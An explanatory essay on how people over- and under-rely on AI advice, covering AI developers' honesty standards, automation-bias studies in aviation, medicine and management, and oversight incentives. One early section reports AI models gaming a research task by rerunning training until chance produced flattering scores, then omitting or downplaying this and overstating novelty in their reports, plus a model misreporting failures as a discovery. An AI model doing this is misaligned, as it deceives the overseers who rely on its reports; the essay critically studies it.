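Anthropic and OpenAI have both published standards that would rule out much of this. *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the character the company wants its Claude models to have. Claude should not tell even white lies, create false urgency or use dishonest persuasion, and it should avoid "conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it actually has". The constitution also counts selective emphasis as a form of deception, even when every statement is true. *Model Integrity and Character* quotes a further passage from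 it, under which Claude may influence people only by legitimate means such as sharing evidence and providing demonstrations.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which the company reorganised around five values in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty in the Spec means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Another value is to strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes an earlier version, which already told models not to steer users in pursuit of an agenda.

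Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that allows a model to point out consequences a user has overlooked, but not to treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision already made. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents differ mainly in form, since OpenAI mostly writes rules for action and Anthropic mostly describes a character.

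How firmly a rule binds a model affects how it states uncertainty. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the rules of a 2025 version, in which "Do not lie" and "Don't be sycophantic" applied unless a user explicitly overrode them. "Express uncertainty" was only a guideline, a weaker default that the context could override. Anthropic lists calibration as a component of honesty, which it wants to work almost like an absolute rule. But it also counts needless caveats and vague, over-cautious answers as failures, so a model has to judge which expressions of doubt are useful.

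These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave and are no evidence that the models do so. OpenAI writes that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) notes. In April 2025, when the Spec already included a rule against sycophancy, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o within days because the model flattered users too heavily.

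*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports tests in which the research group Epoch AI gave six leading models tasks from its own work. None met the standard the group expects of an employee. In research tasks, the models struggled to pick out the key findings and preferred their own output to better human work. A buyer therefore gains little by asking a model to grade its own report.

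*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment from an earlier round of the same project, in which GPT-6 Astra tested other models but set the limit on their output too low. As a result, 22% of the runs could not return an answer. Astra mistakenly presented these failures as an important discovery about what the models could do.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) report more troubling behaviour. They gave Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of processor time each to invent a better way of training models. When the two models made little progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a flattering score. Repeated runs can make even a useless method look good, just as backtesting many worthless trading strategies can turn up one that looks profitable. Records of the models' reasoning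 show that both recognised the reruns would inflate their scores, and Fable 5 described its own as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

Fable 5's report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both reports overstated how new their methods were. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups contained little that was directly untrue, so a reader who checked each sentence would have missed the problem. Results from two models on one task can't show how common this is, but both models fell short of their developers' standards on a point that changes what the result means.

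### One finding, written two ways

Suppose a factory asks an AI to search two years of records for causes of machine failures. Nobody suspected the bearing supplier except one manager, who had complained about late deliveries. The AI reports that machines fail more often in the week after a delivery arrives late. A persuasive report might read:

> We have found the hidden cause of your breakdowns, and you were right to worry about this supplier. Machines fail 2.4 times as often after a late delivery, because worn bearings stay in service while your crews wait for replacements. Every month you stay with this supplier puts production at risk. We recommend changing suppliers this quarter.

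A candid report on the same finding might read:

> Machines failed 12 times in the 20 weeks that followed a late delivery, and 21 times in the other 84 weeks. The search covered 400 patterns, and about six meaningless ones would look at least this strong by chance. There is about a 40% chance that the link will hold in new data, and a 25% chance that late deliveries cause the failures. The most likely alternative explanation is busy periods, when the supplier falls behind and your machines run longer. Fourteen machines use no parts from this supplier, so you could test this by checking whether they also failed more often in those 20 weeks. You already have the records, and the comparison should take an afternoon.

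The 2.4 in the persuasive report is correct (0.60 failures a week against 0.25). If late deliveries made no difference, 12 or more of the 33 failures would fall in those 20 weeks by chance only about 1.5% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the AI tried 400 patterns. Suppose that 2% of patterns in earlier searches proved to be real, and half of the real ones looked this strong. Then about four real patterns and six accidental ones among the 400 would look this strong, which gives the 40%. Readers of the persuasive report could not work this out, because it omits the number of patterns tried.

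If changing suppliers costs $30,000 and saves $60,000 when late deliveries are to blame, the manager should change only if the probability that they are to blame is above 50%. At 25%, changing immediately loses $15,000 on average. Suppose the comparison points to the supplier 80% of the time if the supplier is to blame, and 20% if not. A result against the supplier would then raise the probability to 57%. Changing only after such a result would gain $1,500 on average, minus the cost of the afternoon spent on the comparison.

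The candid report also distinguishes the pattern from its cause. If busy periods cause the failures, a new supplier won't reduce them, even if the link between late deliveries and failures holds next year. The manager could still use the link to schedule extra inspections after late deliveries.

### Whether candour makes people ignore good advice

A developer might worry that the manager will read "25%" and dismiss the candid report, and some evidence supports this. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions with help from an AI search tool. People agreed with the tool less often when its answers began with words such as "I'm not sure, but", but their own answers became more accurate because they followed less of the wrong advice. The impersonal wording "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect.

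That gain depends on the AI being wrong fairly often or expressing doubt mostly when it is wrong. If an AI is right nine times in ten and adds "I'm not sure" to every answer, it will discourage people from following good advice without helping them identify the wrong answers.

Expressing uncertainty in numbers seems to harm trust less than expressing it in vague words. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues ran five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website. Giving a range around a figure, such as an unemployment count, reduced trust only slightly, while saying in words that the figure was uncertain reduced it more. The experiments used official statistics rather than AI findings, but they suggest that "about 40%" would harm trust less than "this may be unreliable".

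Honest advisers are at a greater disadvantage when they compete with others for one budget. A committee that compares an honest estimate of 40% with an inflated 90% will fund the inflated one, unless it knows how often each adviser has been right. Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues (2007) found a similar pattern in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*. People generally find confident witnesses more credible, but an error hurt a witness's credibility more if the witness had been confident about it, and the less confident witness could then seem more credible.

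That correction comes only after someone discovers the error, which may take years in drug development. A committee can shorten the wait by asking every adviser, human or machine, for probabilities on smaller questions it can settle within weeks, such as whether a compound will dissolve or a part will arrive on time. Good calibration on these questions doesn't guarantee good calibration on harder ones, but if the easy predictions an adviser gives a 90% chance come true only 40% of the time, the committee has reason to discount that adviser's other estimates.

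## Over-reliance and under-reliance at work

People sometimes rely too much or too little on automated systems at work, and engineers were studying both errors long before language models existed. In 1995 the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators made the opposite mistake and refused to use automatic controllers that could have helped them. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives these as examples of misuse and disuse, terms from Parasuraman and Riley (1997) that correspond to over-reliance and under-reliance.

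According to Parasuraman and Riley, false alarms are a common cause of disuse, often because designers set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. Suppose an alarm detects every engine fire and sounds falsely on one flight in 1,000. If one flight in 100,000 has a fire, crews will hear about 100 false alarms for every real one. A crew that learns to ignore the alarm will nearly always be right, but it will also ignore the alarm when there is a real fire.

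### Students in a flight simulator

Automation bias is relying on a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment on this bias that Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999. Eighty students flew simulated flights in which they had to track a moving target, watch several gauges, and press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters told this half that the aid, unlike the gauges, was not always right.

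The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The table shows the average number of events students handled correctly. The bottom figure in the wrong-instruction row for students without the aid can be calculated from the totals.

| Events | Students with the aid | Students without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 for which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
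| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 for which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it didn't announce, compared with 3% for students without it, and they followed 65% of its wrong instructions. They still did better overall because the aid was usually right. It raised their accuracy by about 13 points when it was right and lowered it by about 52 points when it failed. If the aid had been right less than about 80% of the time and students had behaved the same way, it would have lowered their overall accuracy.

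The students relied on the aid too much even though they underestimated its reliability. It was 94% reliable both in announcing events and in giving instructions, but they put both figures at about 82%. Those who felt that it had relieved them of responsibility for the gauges made more errors of both kinds, so convenience probably mattered more than trust in it.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulated flights in which a warning system falsely reported an engine fire to professional pilots. The experimenters had reminded them that they could check five other indicators, but nearly all the pilots shut down the engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots wrote that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

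### Why people check a better machine less

Checking takes time, so it makes sense only if it prevents enough harm. Suppose a share e of a machine's outputs are wrong, a check catches a share d of those errors, each error that gets through costs L, and each check costs c. Checking every output is worthwhile if

e × d × L > c.

Suppose each error an AI makes costs $100, and each check costs $2 and catches 90% of errors. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, a check prevents $9 in losses on average, so a sensible user checks every output. Of the 100 errors in 1,000 outputs, ten get through. If the developer reduces the error rate to 1%, a check prevents only $0.90 in losses on average, so a sensible user stops checking. All ten errors in 1,000 outputs then get through, the same number as before the improvement.

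The better machine has not reduced the number of errors that reach the outside world, but the total cost has fallen from 3,000 to 1,000 because nobody spends anything on checks. Skipping these checks is not a mistake, but it would be a mistake for the same user to stop checking an output for which an error would cost 1,000. Checking that output would save 9 on average, even with the better machine.

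People also have to guess how often the AI is wrong, and after a short run of good results they may stop checking too soon. They then miss many of the later errors, so they never correct their low estimate of the failure rate.

### Doctors who follow wrong advice

Some of the largest effects appear in mammography. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious mammograms looked on the standard scale, and gave them suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

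| Radiologists | Mammograms rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Mammograms rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the second group wrong. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of AI's effect on doctors' reasoning, warns against applying these figures to ordinary practice, because the researchers had simulated the AI. The ten correct suggestions at the start also gave the radiologists good reason to expect the later ones to be correct.

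A newer study used a commercial AI and tracked the readers' eyes with cameras. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026) reports that ten readers studied 60 cases without AI and again with it at least six weeks later. In the 14 cases where the AI failed to mark a cancer, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, and they looked at the images slightly less intently. *Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, gives the readers' median experience in Britain's breast-screening programme as 14 years.

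False alarms did less harm. When the AI marked something on a normal mammogram, the readers correctly dismissed the case 39% of the time, up from 21% without AI. The scores shown beside the marks may have reassured them. On one normal mammogram, the marks had scores of only 10 to 35%, and the number of readers who wanted to recall the patient fell from six to two.

Readers can check the places an AI marks, but they have no particular place to look for what it failed to mark. Discovery systems have the same weakness, because people study the candidates the AI lists and seldom look at the thousands it leaves out.

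Language models can mislead doctors trained to use them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

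The physicians given flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given error-free ones scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the drop was about 28 points in each of those cases. But every physician had access to AI advice, so the trial can't show whether advice that is wrong half the time is worse than no advice.

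Reading a model's reasoning may not protect people from being misled by its answers. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), physicians who saw a misleading response often kept their answer or changed it for the worse, and reading the model's reasoning didn't reduce the effect.

One trial with real patients showed less sign of over-reliance. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) tested whether a program could distinguish the notes of doctors who had an AI's report from those of doctors who didn't. The program did little better than chance, so the doctors were probably not copying the AI's assessments. The result doesn't show whether they would have caught a serious error, because the researchers did not plant any.

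### Doctors who leave good advice unused

Physicians can also gain little from a model that does better than they do. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases, half of them with access to a language model. Those with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Physicians may have missed some of the model's good advice because they didn't ask the questions that would have brought it out.

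Radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own reading in an experiment by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues (2023), *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. The professional radiologists read chest X-rays with or without the AI's predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their diagnoses, but the predictions did not do so consistently, although the AI was as accurate as many of the radiologists.

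The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose a radiologist's reading alone puts the odds of a disease at 4 to 1, and the AI's prediction alone would do the same. If the two are independent, together they raise the odds to 16 to 1, or 94%. If the AI has only responded to the shadow the radiologist already noticed, the odds stay at 4 to 1, or 80%. A radiologist who ignores the overlap will be too confident when the AI agrees, and may still give it too little weight when it disagrees.

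Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can overcome these errors, a hospital should usually give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI. That would also save radiologists' time, but it depends on knowing in advance which cases suit the AI.

### Managers who overrule good advice

Companies have an advantage over laboratories in studying overrides, because they can often see the result in sales or staff turnover. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that hired people for routine service work, similar to data entry or answering calls. The firms introduced an online test that rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but could hire whomever they liked.

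Turnover was the firms' main worry, since half their workers left within 99 days and new workers spent their first weeks in paid training. Green hires stayed about 12 days longer than yellow hires, who stayed about 18 days longer than red hires. The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while passing over a green one, or a red applicant while passing over a yellow or green one. They then divided the manager's total by the largest number possible with those applicants.

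The 445 managers made 22% of the possible exceptions on average. Workers hired by managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher left 6 to 7% sooner. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed, those who made more should have hired better workers. Introducing the test lengthened the average stay by about 26% at locations with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% where the rate was one standard deviation higher.

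The researchers also compared people from the same pool of applicants. Greens whom a manager had passed over for a red, but hired in a later month, stayed about 14% longer than the red, and yellows stayed about 12% longer. In the firms that measured hourly output, exceptions brought no gain, so managers don't seem to have been trading longer stays for more productive workers.

The researchers could see who was hired but not who received an offer, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would seem to have overruled the test. The result held when they looked only at pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, which makes this explanation less likely. Managers were also not randomly assigned to make exceptions, and some exceptions may have been well judged even though the average result was negative.

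Managers at the clothing retailer Zara overruled software that recommended prices for clearance sales, even after a successful trial. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca studied the software in *Believing in Analytics*. According to IESE, the business school where Sáez de Tejada Cuenca works, managers who followed the recommendations in a pilot test increased clearance revenue by almost 6%. After Zara introduced the software worldwide, managers sometimes ignored more than half of its recommendations. They cut prices when it recommended keeping them unchanged.

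A manager who sees unsold coats piling up in a stockroom has an obvious reason to cut the price, but the revenue lost by cutting too early is harder to see. UCLA Anderson Review reports that managers followed more of the software's advice after small changes to the information on their screens, though the underlying calculation stayed the same. It recommends that such software emphasise revenue, the result the company wants. Unlike the laboratory remedies for algorithm aversion, this approach shows managers more clearly what their own choices cost.

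Sometimes people reject advice because following it is more work. Kohei Kawaguchi designed an algorithm that advised workers in the Tokyo area on which drinks to stock in vending machines, and tested it in a field experiment. According to HKUST (2022), Kawaguchi's university, the workers were reluctant to follow the advice even though the company paid them to raise sales, and they gave the extra work as their main reason. A worker who has to empty and refill a machine for a slightly larger bonus may be right to refuse, even if the advice would benefit the company.

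Kawaguchi's *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm* reports that the workers followed more of the algorithm's advice once it used their own sales forecasts. They may have liked having a say, as in the experiments where people could adjust a model's forecasts, or the workers' forecasts may have added knowledge that the algorithm lacked. The advice would be better only in the second case.

### When the person knows something the machine doesn't

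Some overrides use knowledge that the algorithm lacks. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports a field experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency, where managers assigned cases to some analysts and an algorithm assigned them to others. Replacing the managers reduced the share of cases completed on time by 5 percentage points, presumably because they knew which analysts were quick with which cases, information the algorithm lacked. In the same experiment, suggesting a completion date raised the on-time share by about 4 points, so a machine could still have been useful if it had left the assignments to managers.

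*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020) found a similar split at a car parts retailer. Letting merchants overrule a data-driven tool lowered profit overall but raised it for products whose sales were still growing. The tool learned from past sales, which are a poor guide to demand for a new part. A merchant may know that a new car model is becoming popular before this shows up in the sales data.

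Companies can find out which employee overrides of an algorithm help by blocking some of them. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues did this at the online fashion retailer Zalando. Blocking the overrides raised profit on average, with the largest benefit for products that a model had predicted would suffer most from them and a smaller benefit for the others. A company could therefore keep the overrides that tend to help and block the rest, which would be better than always trusting either the staff or the algorithm.

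When a finding is novel, the lack of past data makes the machine less reliable, but it also leaves experts without relevant experience. In that case, an expert who wants to overrule the machine should at least be able to name a relevant fact that the machine lacks.

### Why the combination can be worse than the machine

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) compared human-AI combinations with people and AI working alone in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments. The combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is Cohen's d with a small correction for sample size.

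People and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Combinations also tended to do worse than the better of the two alone in tasks that involved choosing between options, but showed signs of a gain in tasks that involved creating something, such as a text.

Suppose an AI answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, a person answers 70 correctly, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on 38 questions, with the AI right on 24 and the person right on 14. They will agree on the other 62 and be right on 56 of them.

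| How the person settles the 38 disagreements | Correct answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Always keeps their own answer | 70 |
| Chooses at random | 75 |
| Always follows the AI | 80 |
| Always knows who is right | 94 |

To do better than the AI alone, the person has to settle more than 24 of the 38 disagreements correctly. This is harder than it sounds, and a person who sometimes overrules the AI correctly may still leave the pair doing worse than the AI alone. But only the person is right on 14 of the questions, and a company loses the chance to get those right if it removes people from the decision entirely.

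The experiments in the meta-analysis were published between 2020 and mid-2023. AI systems have improved a great deal since then, so people probably now reduce the AI's performance on more tasks.

### The best move and the moves after it

In most experiments, one decision doesn't affect the next. But acting on a finding usually commits people to further decisions, and a chess experiment suggests that following good advice can make those harder. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues recruited about 300 players from 55 countries, including 36 with official master titles. In some games, an AI showed players the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it only alerted them that the moment was critical. In the rest, they played without help.

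Players who saw the best move played better on that move, but they made more mistakes and took longer to decide on later moves without help. Alerts improved the immediate move less, but players also did better on the moves that followed. Both kinds of help were better than none. An alert alone gave expert players more than 70% of the benefit of seeing the best move, and gave weaker players less.

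The researchers think being given the answer interrupted players' thinking and reduced their effort. The resulting position may also have been hard to play. A strong engine chooses a move partly for what it makes possible several moves later, and a player who doesn't know the plan may be unable to carry it out. Players who found the move themselves after an alert would at least have had a plan of their own.

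A chemist who makes an AI's compound without knowing why it should work is in much the same situation. If the first test disappoints, the chemist has to decide whether to change the dose, alter the molecule or give up, and knowing why the compound was expected to work would help with each choice. This is less of a problem if the AI can also advise on the later steps, which it couldn't do in the chess games. But a company that expects to change suppliers or lose access to a system should consider that it may have to continue the AI's plan without understanding it.

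### Deciding before seeing the advice

People who see a machine's answer first may never form their own, so several researchers have made people decide before seeing it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested this design and two others: making people wait for the advice, and letting them choose whether to see it. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation together. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a developer who went by customer satisfaction would probably remove them.

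Other early results were encouraging. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) found that veterinary radiologists agreed with an AI less often when they recorded their own reading first. Ben Green and Yiling Chen (2019) found that deciding first improved people's final accuracy.

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, found that people were more likely to accept an AI's wrong advice if they made their own decision before seeing it. They asked 298 people to imagine working in a university's student support office and predict whether each of 15 real students would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI was right about 11 students and wrong about four. About half the participants decided first, then saw the AI's prediction and could change their answer. The rest saw the prediction immediately. The odds of accepting wrong advice were about 1.6 times as high for those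 who decided first, whether or not the AI gave an explanation.

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Green and Chen measured accuracy, which can rise even while people accept more wrong advice. Fogliato's team measured agreement, which can fall because people reject more of the right advice. Buçinca's team did measure over-reliance, but compared the new designs against explanations, which can themselves increase over-reliance.

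People's knowledge probably matters too. A veterinary radiologist who has studied an X-ray has reasons to defend their first reading. Spillner's participants were right 67% of the time before they saw the advice, slightly less often than the AI, and many may have welcomed a second opinion. The researchers suggest that the effort of deciding had made participants more open to the advice. In Xu's dermatology experiment, physicians depended more on the AI when they saw its answer first, which also fits the idea that deciding first helps experts.

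Spillner's study included only four wrong predictions, nobody's future was at stake, and the AI's explanations came from simple rules instead of a working model. Still, the result is enough to show that a workflow that protects experts in one job can't be assumed to work in another. Deciding first would also do little for a finding like the retinal one, where people could only have guessed.

### Pauses, warnings and training

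A forced pause works only if people can use the time. Charvi Rastogi and colleagues (2022) found in *Deciding Fast and Slow* that people with more time for a decision were less likely to stick with an AI's wrong prediction, but those people had information of their own to study. Someone with a black-box recommendation and nothing to compare it with would gain more from using a day to run a pilot test than from thinking it over.

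Warnings can direct attention to the recommendations that most need it. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this with 72 physicians in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. All could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, and three of its recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard benchmark and a traffic light with a numerical rating for each recommendation. Their diagnostic reasoning scores were 7.6 points higher than the other half's (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

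The traffic light gave physicians new evidence about each recommendation, not just a reminder to be careful, because it averaged the ratings of three language models from different developers. Those models may easily spot an error that a researcher has inserted, but they could well share a mistake that ChatGPT makes on its own, and the light would then show green for a wrong recommendation. A fairer test would use ChatGPT's natural errors.

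Training people about automation bias helps somewhat. In a second experiment, Skitka gave 144 students one of three kinds of training before they used the flight simulator's aid. Students who learned only that they could verify the aid's instructions followed an average of 3.84 of six wrong ones. Students who learned about automation bias and how to avoid it followed 2.59, which is about a third fewer but still 43% of the wrong instructions. The training did not reduce the number of events they missed when the aid did not announce them.

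Simpler measures had no detectable effect. Telling students they must verify every instruction did not significantly reduce their errors, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. Adding a second crew member didn't help either, although both students were responsible for watching the gauges. Companies often rely on such measures, perhaps because an instruction to check everything is easy to write.

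People might learn more from practice with real errors than from instructions. Airports already use software that occasionally inserts the image of a weapon into an X-ray of a passenger's bag, so that screeners keep looking for something they would otherwise almost never see. A laboratory could similarly slip compounds it knows are useless into an AI's list and count how many its chemists approve. It could also add known successes and count how many the chemists reject, and it would have both counts without waiting for a drug trial.

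People may also check more when they feel answerable for the outcome. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, found that professional pilots who felt accountable for their performance double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. But the experimenters' attempt to create that feeling, by telling some pilots they would be held to account, had no significant effect. Pilots who are already careful may simply be more likely to feel accountable.

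## Who bears the loss when the advice is wrong

Pilots who felt accountable checked their instruments more carefully, but fear of blame can also lead people to reject advice that would benefit their employer. A manager who approves a risky project may take most of the blame if it fails, while the company keeps most of the profit if it succeeds.

Suppose the research director must choose between a conventional project and an AI's unexplained pick that has already passed its pilot. Each costs 10 and pays 50 if it succeeds, and the director earns a bonus of 1 for either success. If the conventional project fails, the director loses only 0.5 in reputation, because colleagues would have chosen it too. If the AI's pick fails, the director loses 3, because people will ask why the director followed a machine that gave no reasons.

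| Project | Chance of success | Company's average gain | Director's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 50% | 15 | 0.25 |
| AI's pick | 59% | about 19 | about −0.65 |

The director will choose the conventional project, and would prefer the AI's pick only if its chance of success were above 81%. This is under-reliance, even though the director may trust the AI completely.

People can also use the AI as an excuse. Suppose the company tells its staff to follow the AI, so the director loses nothing when a pick fails. The director then has a reason to fund all 200 of the AI's original picks without a pilot. The 30 successes would bring the director 30 in bonuses, while the company would lose 500.

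An experiment with more than 1,200 managers suggests that describing an AI as an employee shifts responsibility from people to the AI. Kropp, Bedard and colleagues (2026) report in *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* that managers found 18% fewer errors when the experimenters described the AI this way. The share of responsibility they assigned to individual people fell by 9 percentage points, and the AI's share rose by 8. A company can't dismiss an AI or withhold its bonus, so responsibility that moves to the AI no longer gives anybody a reason to be careful.

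### When disagreeing with the machine is the risk

Once a machine is in common use, people may be blamed for ignoring it rather than for following it. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in hypothetical lawsuits. In one case, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain.

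| What the mock jurors learned about the AI | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The case did not mention AI | just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and jurors learned how often its "normal" results are wrong | about 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. The AI's agreement helped the radiologist's defence a little, but disagreeing with a correct AI hurt it a lot. A radiologist who worries about lawsuits therefore has a reason to accept an AI's warning even when the scan looks normal. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, points out that patients then suffer anxiety and unnecessary tests.

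Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a follow-up study in which 282 mock jurors judged a radiologist who had wrongly overruled an AI's alert about a bleed. Nearly 75% found a breach of duty when the radiologist had read the scan once, after the alert, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after. The extra reading did not help the patient, so a hospital could reduce its legal risk this way without catching any more bleeds.

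Both studies used hypothetical cases in which the doctor had missed something, so they don't show how jurors would treat a doctor who followed a false alarm and harmed a patient with needless treatment. If jurors judged that doctor just as harshly, doctors would have less reason to defer to the AI.

### Choosing not to know the reason

People can also protect themselves by not asking why a machine recommends something. Chan tested this with real loans of $10,000 from a private American lender. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) describes how 2,512 online participants acted as loan officers and compared pairs of unemployed borrowers. The AI put one borrower's risk of default below 10% and the other's above 90%. Participants could follow the AI and favour the safer borrower, or override it and treat the two equally. Some received a fixed bonus of 50 cents, while others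 received a dollar if the borrower repaid.

*Explanations on Mute*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports that about 80% of participants chose to see the AI's prediction, but only about 45% chose to see the explanation. Participants whose bonus depended on borrowers' repayment were more likely than the others to look at the prediction, but also 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation. This difference in avoidance almost disappeared when arbitrary details replaced the borrowers' race and gender, so these participants weren't avoiding the explanation only to save themselves reading.

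When an explanation revealed that race and gender had raised a borrower's predicted risk, participants were 7.4 points more likely to treat the two borrowers equally, which could cost them their bonus. This gave them a reason not to look at the explanation. Chan also let other people penalise participants who had a stake in repayment and followed a biased recommendation. The penalties were 51% higher for those who had chosen not to find out whether race and gender had played a part.

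A second experiment removed the moral conflict and found that people also undervalue explanations by mistake. Participants had to predict whether a borrower the AI labelled "high risk" would repay. The label might have been due to a two-year gap in employment, and participants said how much they would pay to find out. They then learned for free that the borrower had spent the gap earning a professional certificate.

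This fact made the explanation more useful. If the explanation showed that the AI had based its label on the gap, participants would know that the AI had misread it. If the label was based on something else, they would have no such reason to doubt it. Yet the amount they were willing to pay for the explanation fell by 25.6%, and it rose by 23.7% only after a short tutorial took them through the reasoning. Explanations often fail to help people spot wrong advice. This one could have helped because participants had a fact of their own to combine with it, but most did not see that this made it worth buying.

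### Paying somebody to check a machine that is seldom wrong

Users sensibly check a machine less as it improves. A firm that pays someone else to check the outputs has a further problem, because it often can't see whether that person studied an output or just clicked "approve". In that case it can only reward results. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon at the Wharton School showed that these rewards have to rise steeply as the AI gets better, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox.

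Suppose a worker receives a bonus R for each output that turns out to be correct. As before, the AI is wrong in a share e of cases, a check catches a share d of those errors, and each check costs the worker c in effort. Checking raises the chance of the bonus by only e × d, so it is worth the worker's effort only if

R > c/(e × d).

In the table, a check is assumed to cost the worker $2 and catch 90% of errors, and each uncaught error is assumed to cost the firm $10,000.

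| AI's error rate | Bonus needed per correct output | Firm's cost per output with checks | Firm's cost per output without checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $22 | $122 | $1,000 |
| 5% | $44 | $94 | $500 |
| 2% | $111 | $131 | $200 |
| 1% | $222 | $232 | $100 |

The firm pays the bonus on nearly every output, because nearly every output is correct. Its cost is lowest with the AI that is wrong 5% of the time, at $94 per output. If it had to use the AI that is wrong 1% of the time, it would do without checks. If the firm could watch the worker and pay $2 for each real check, the same AI would cost it only $12 per output.

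Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* lists three choices for a rational firm: limit its use of advanced AI, accept occasional failures without oversight, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. It also recommends AI whose weaknesses are predictable. If all the errors of the system with a 1% error rate fell in a recognisable tenth of cases, the error rate there would be 10%. A $22 bonus on those cases alone would be enough, which averages about $2.20 per output across all cases.

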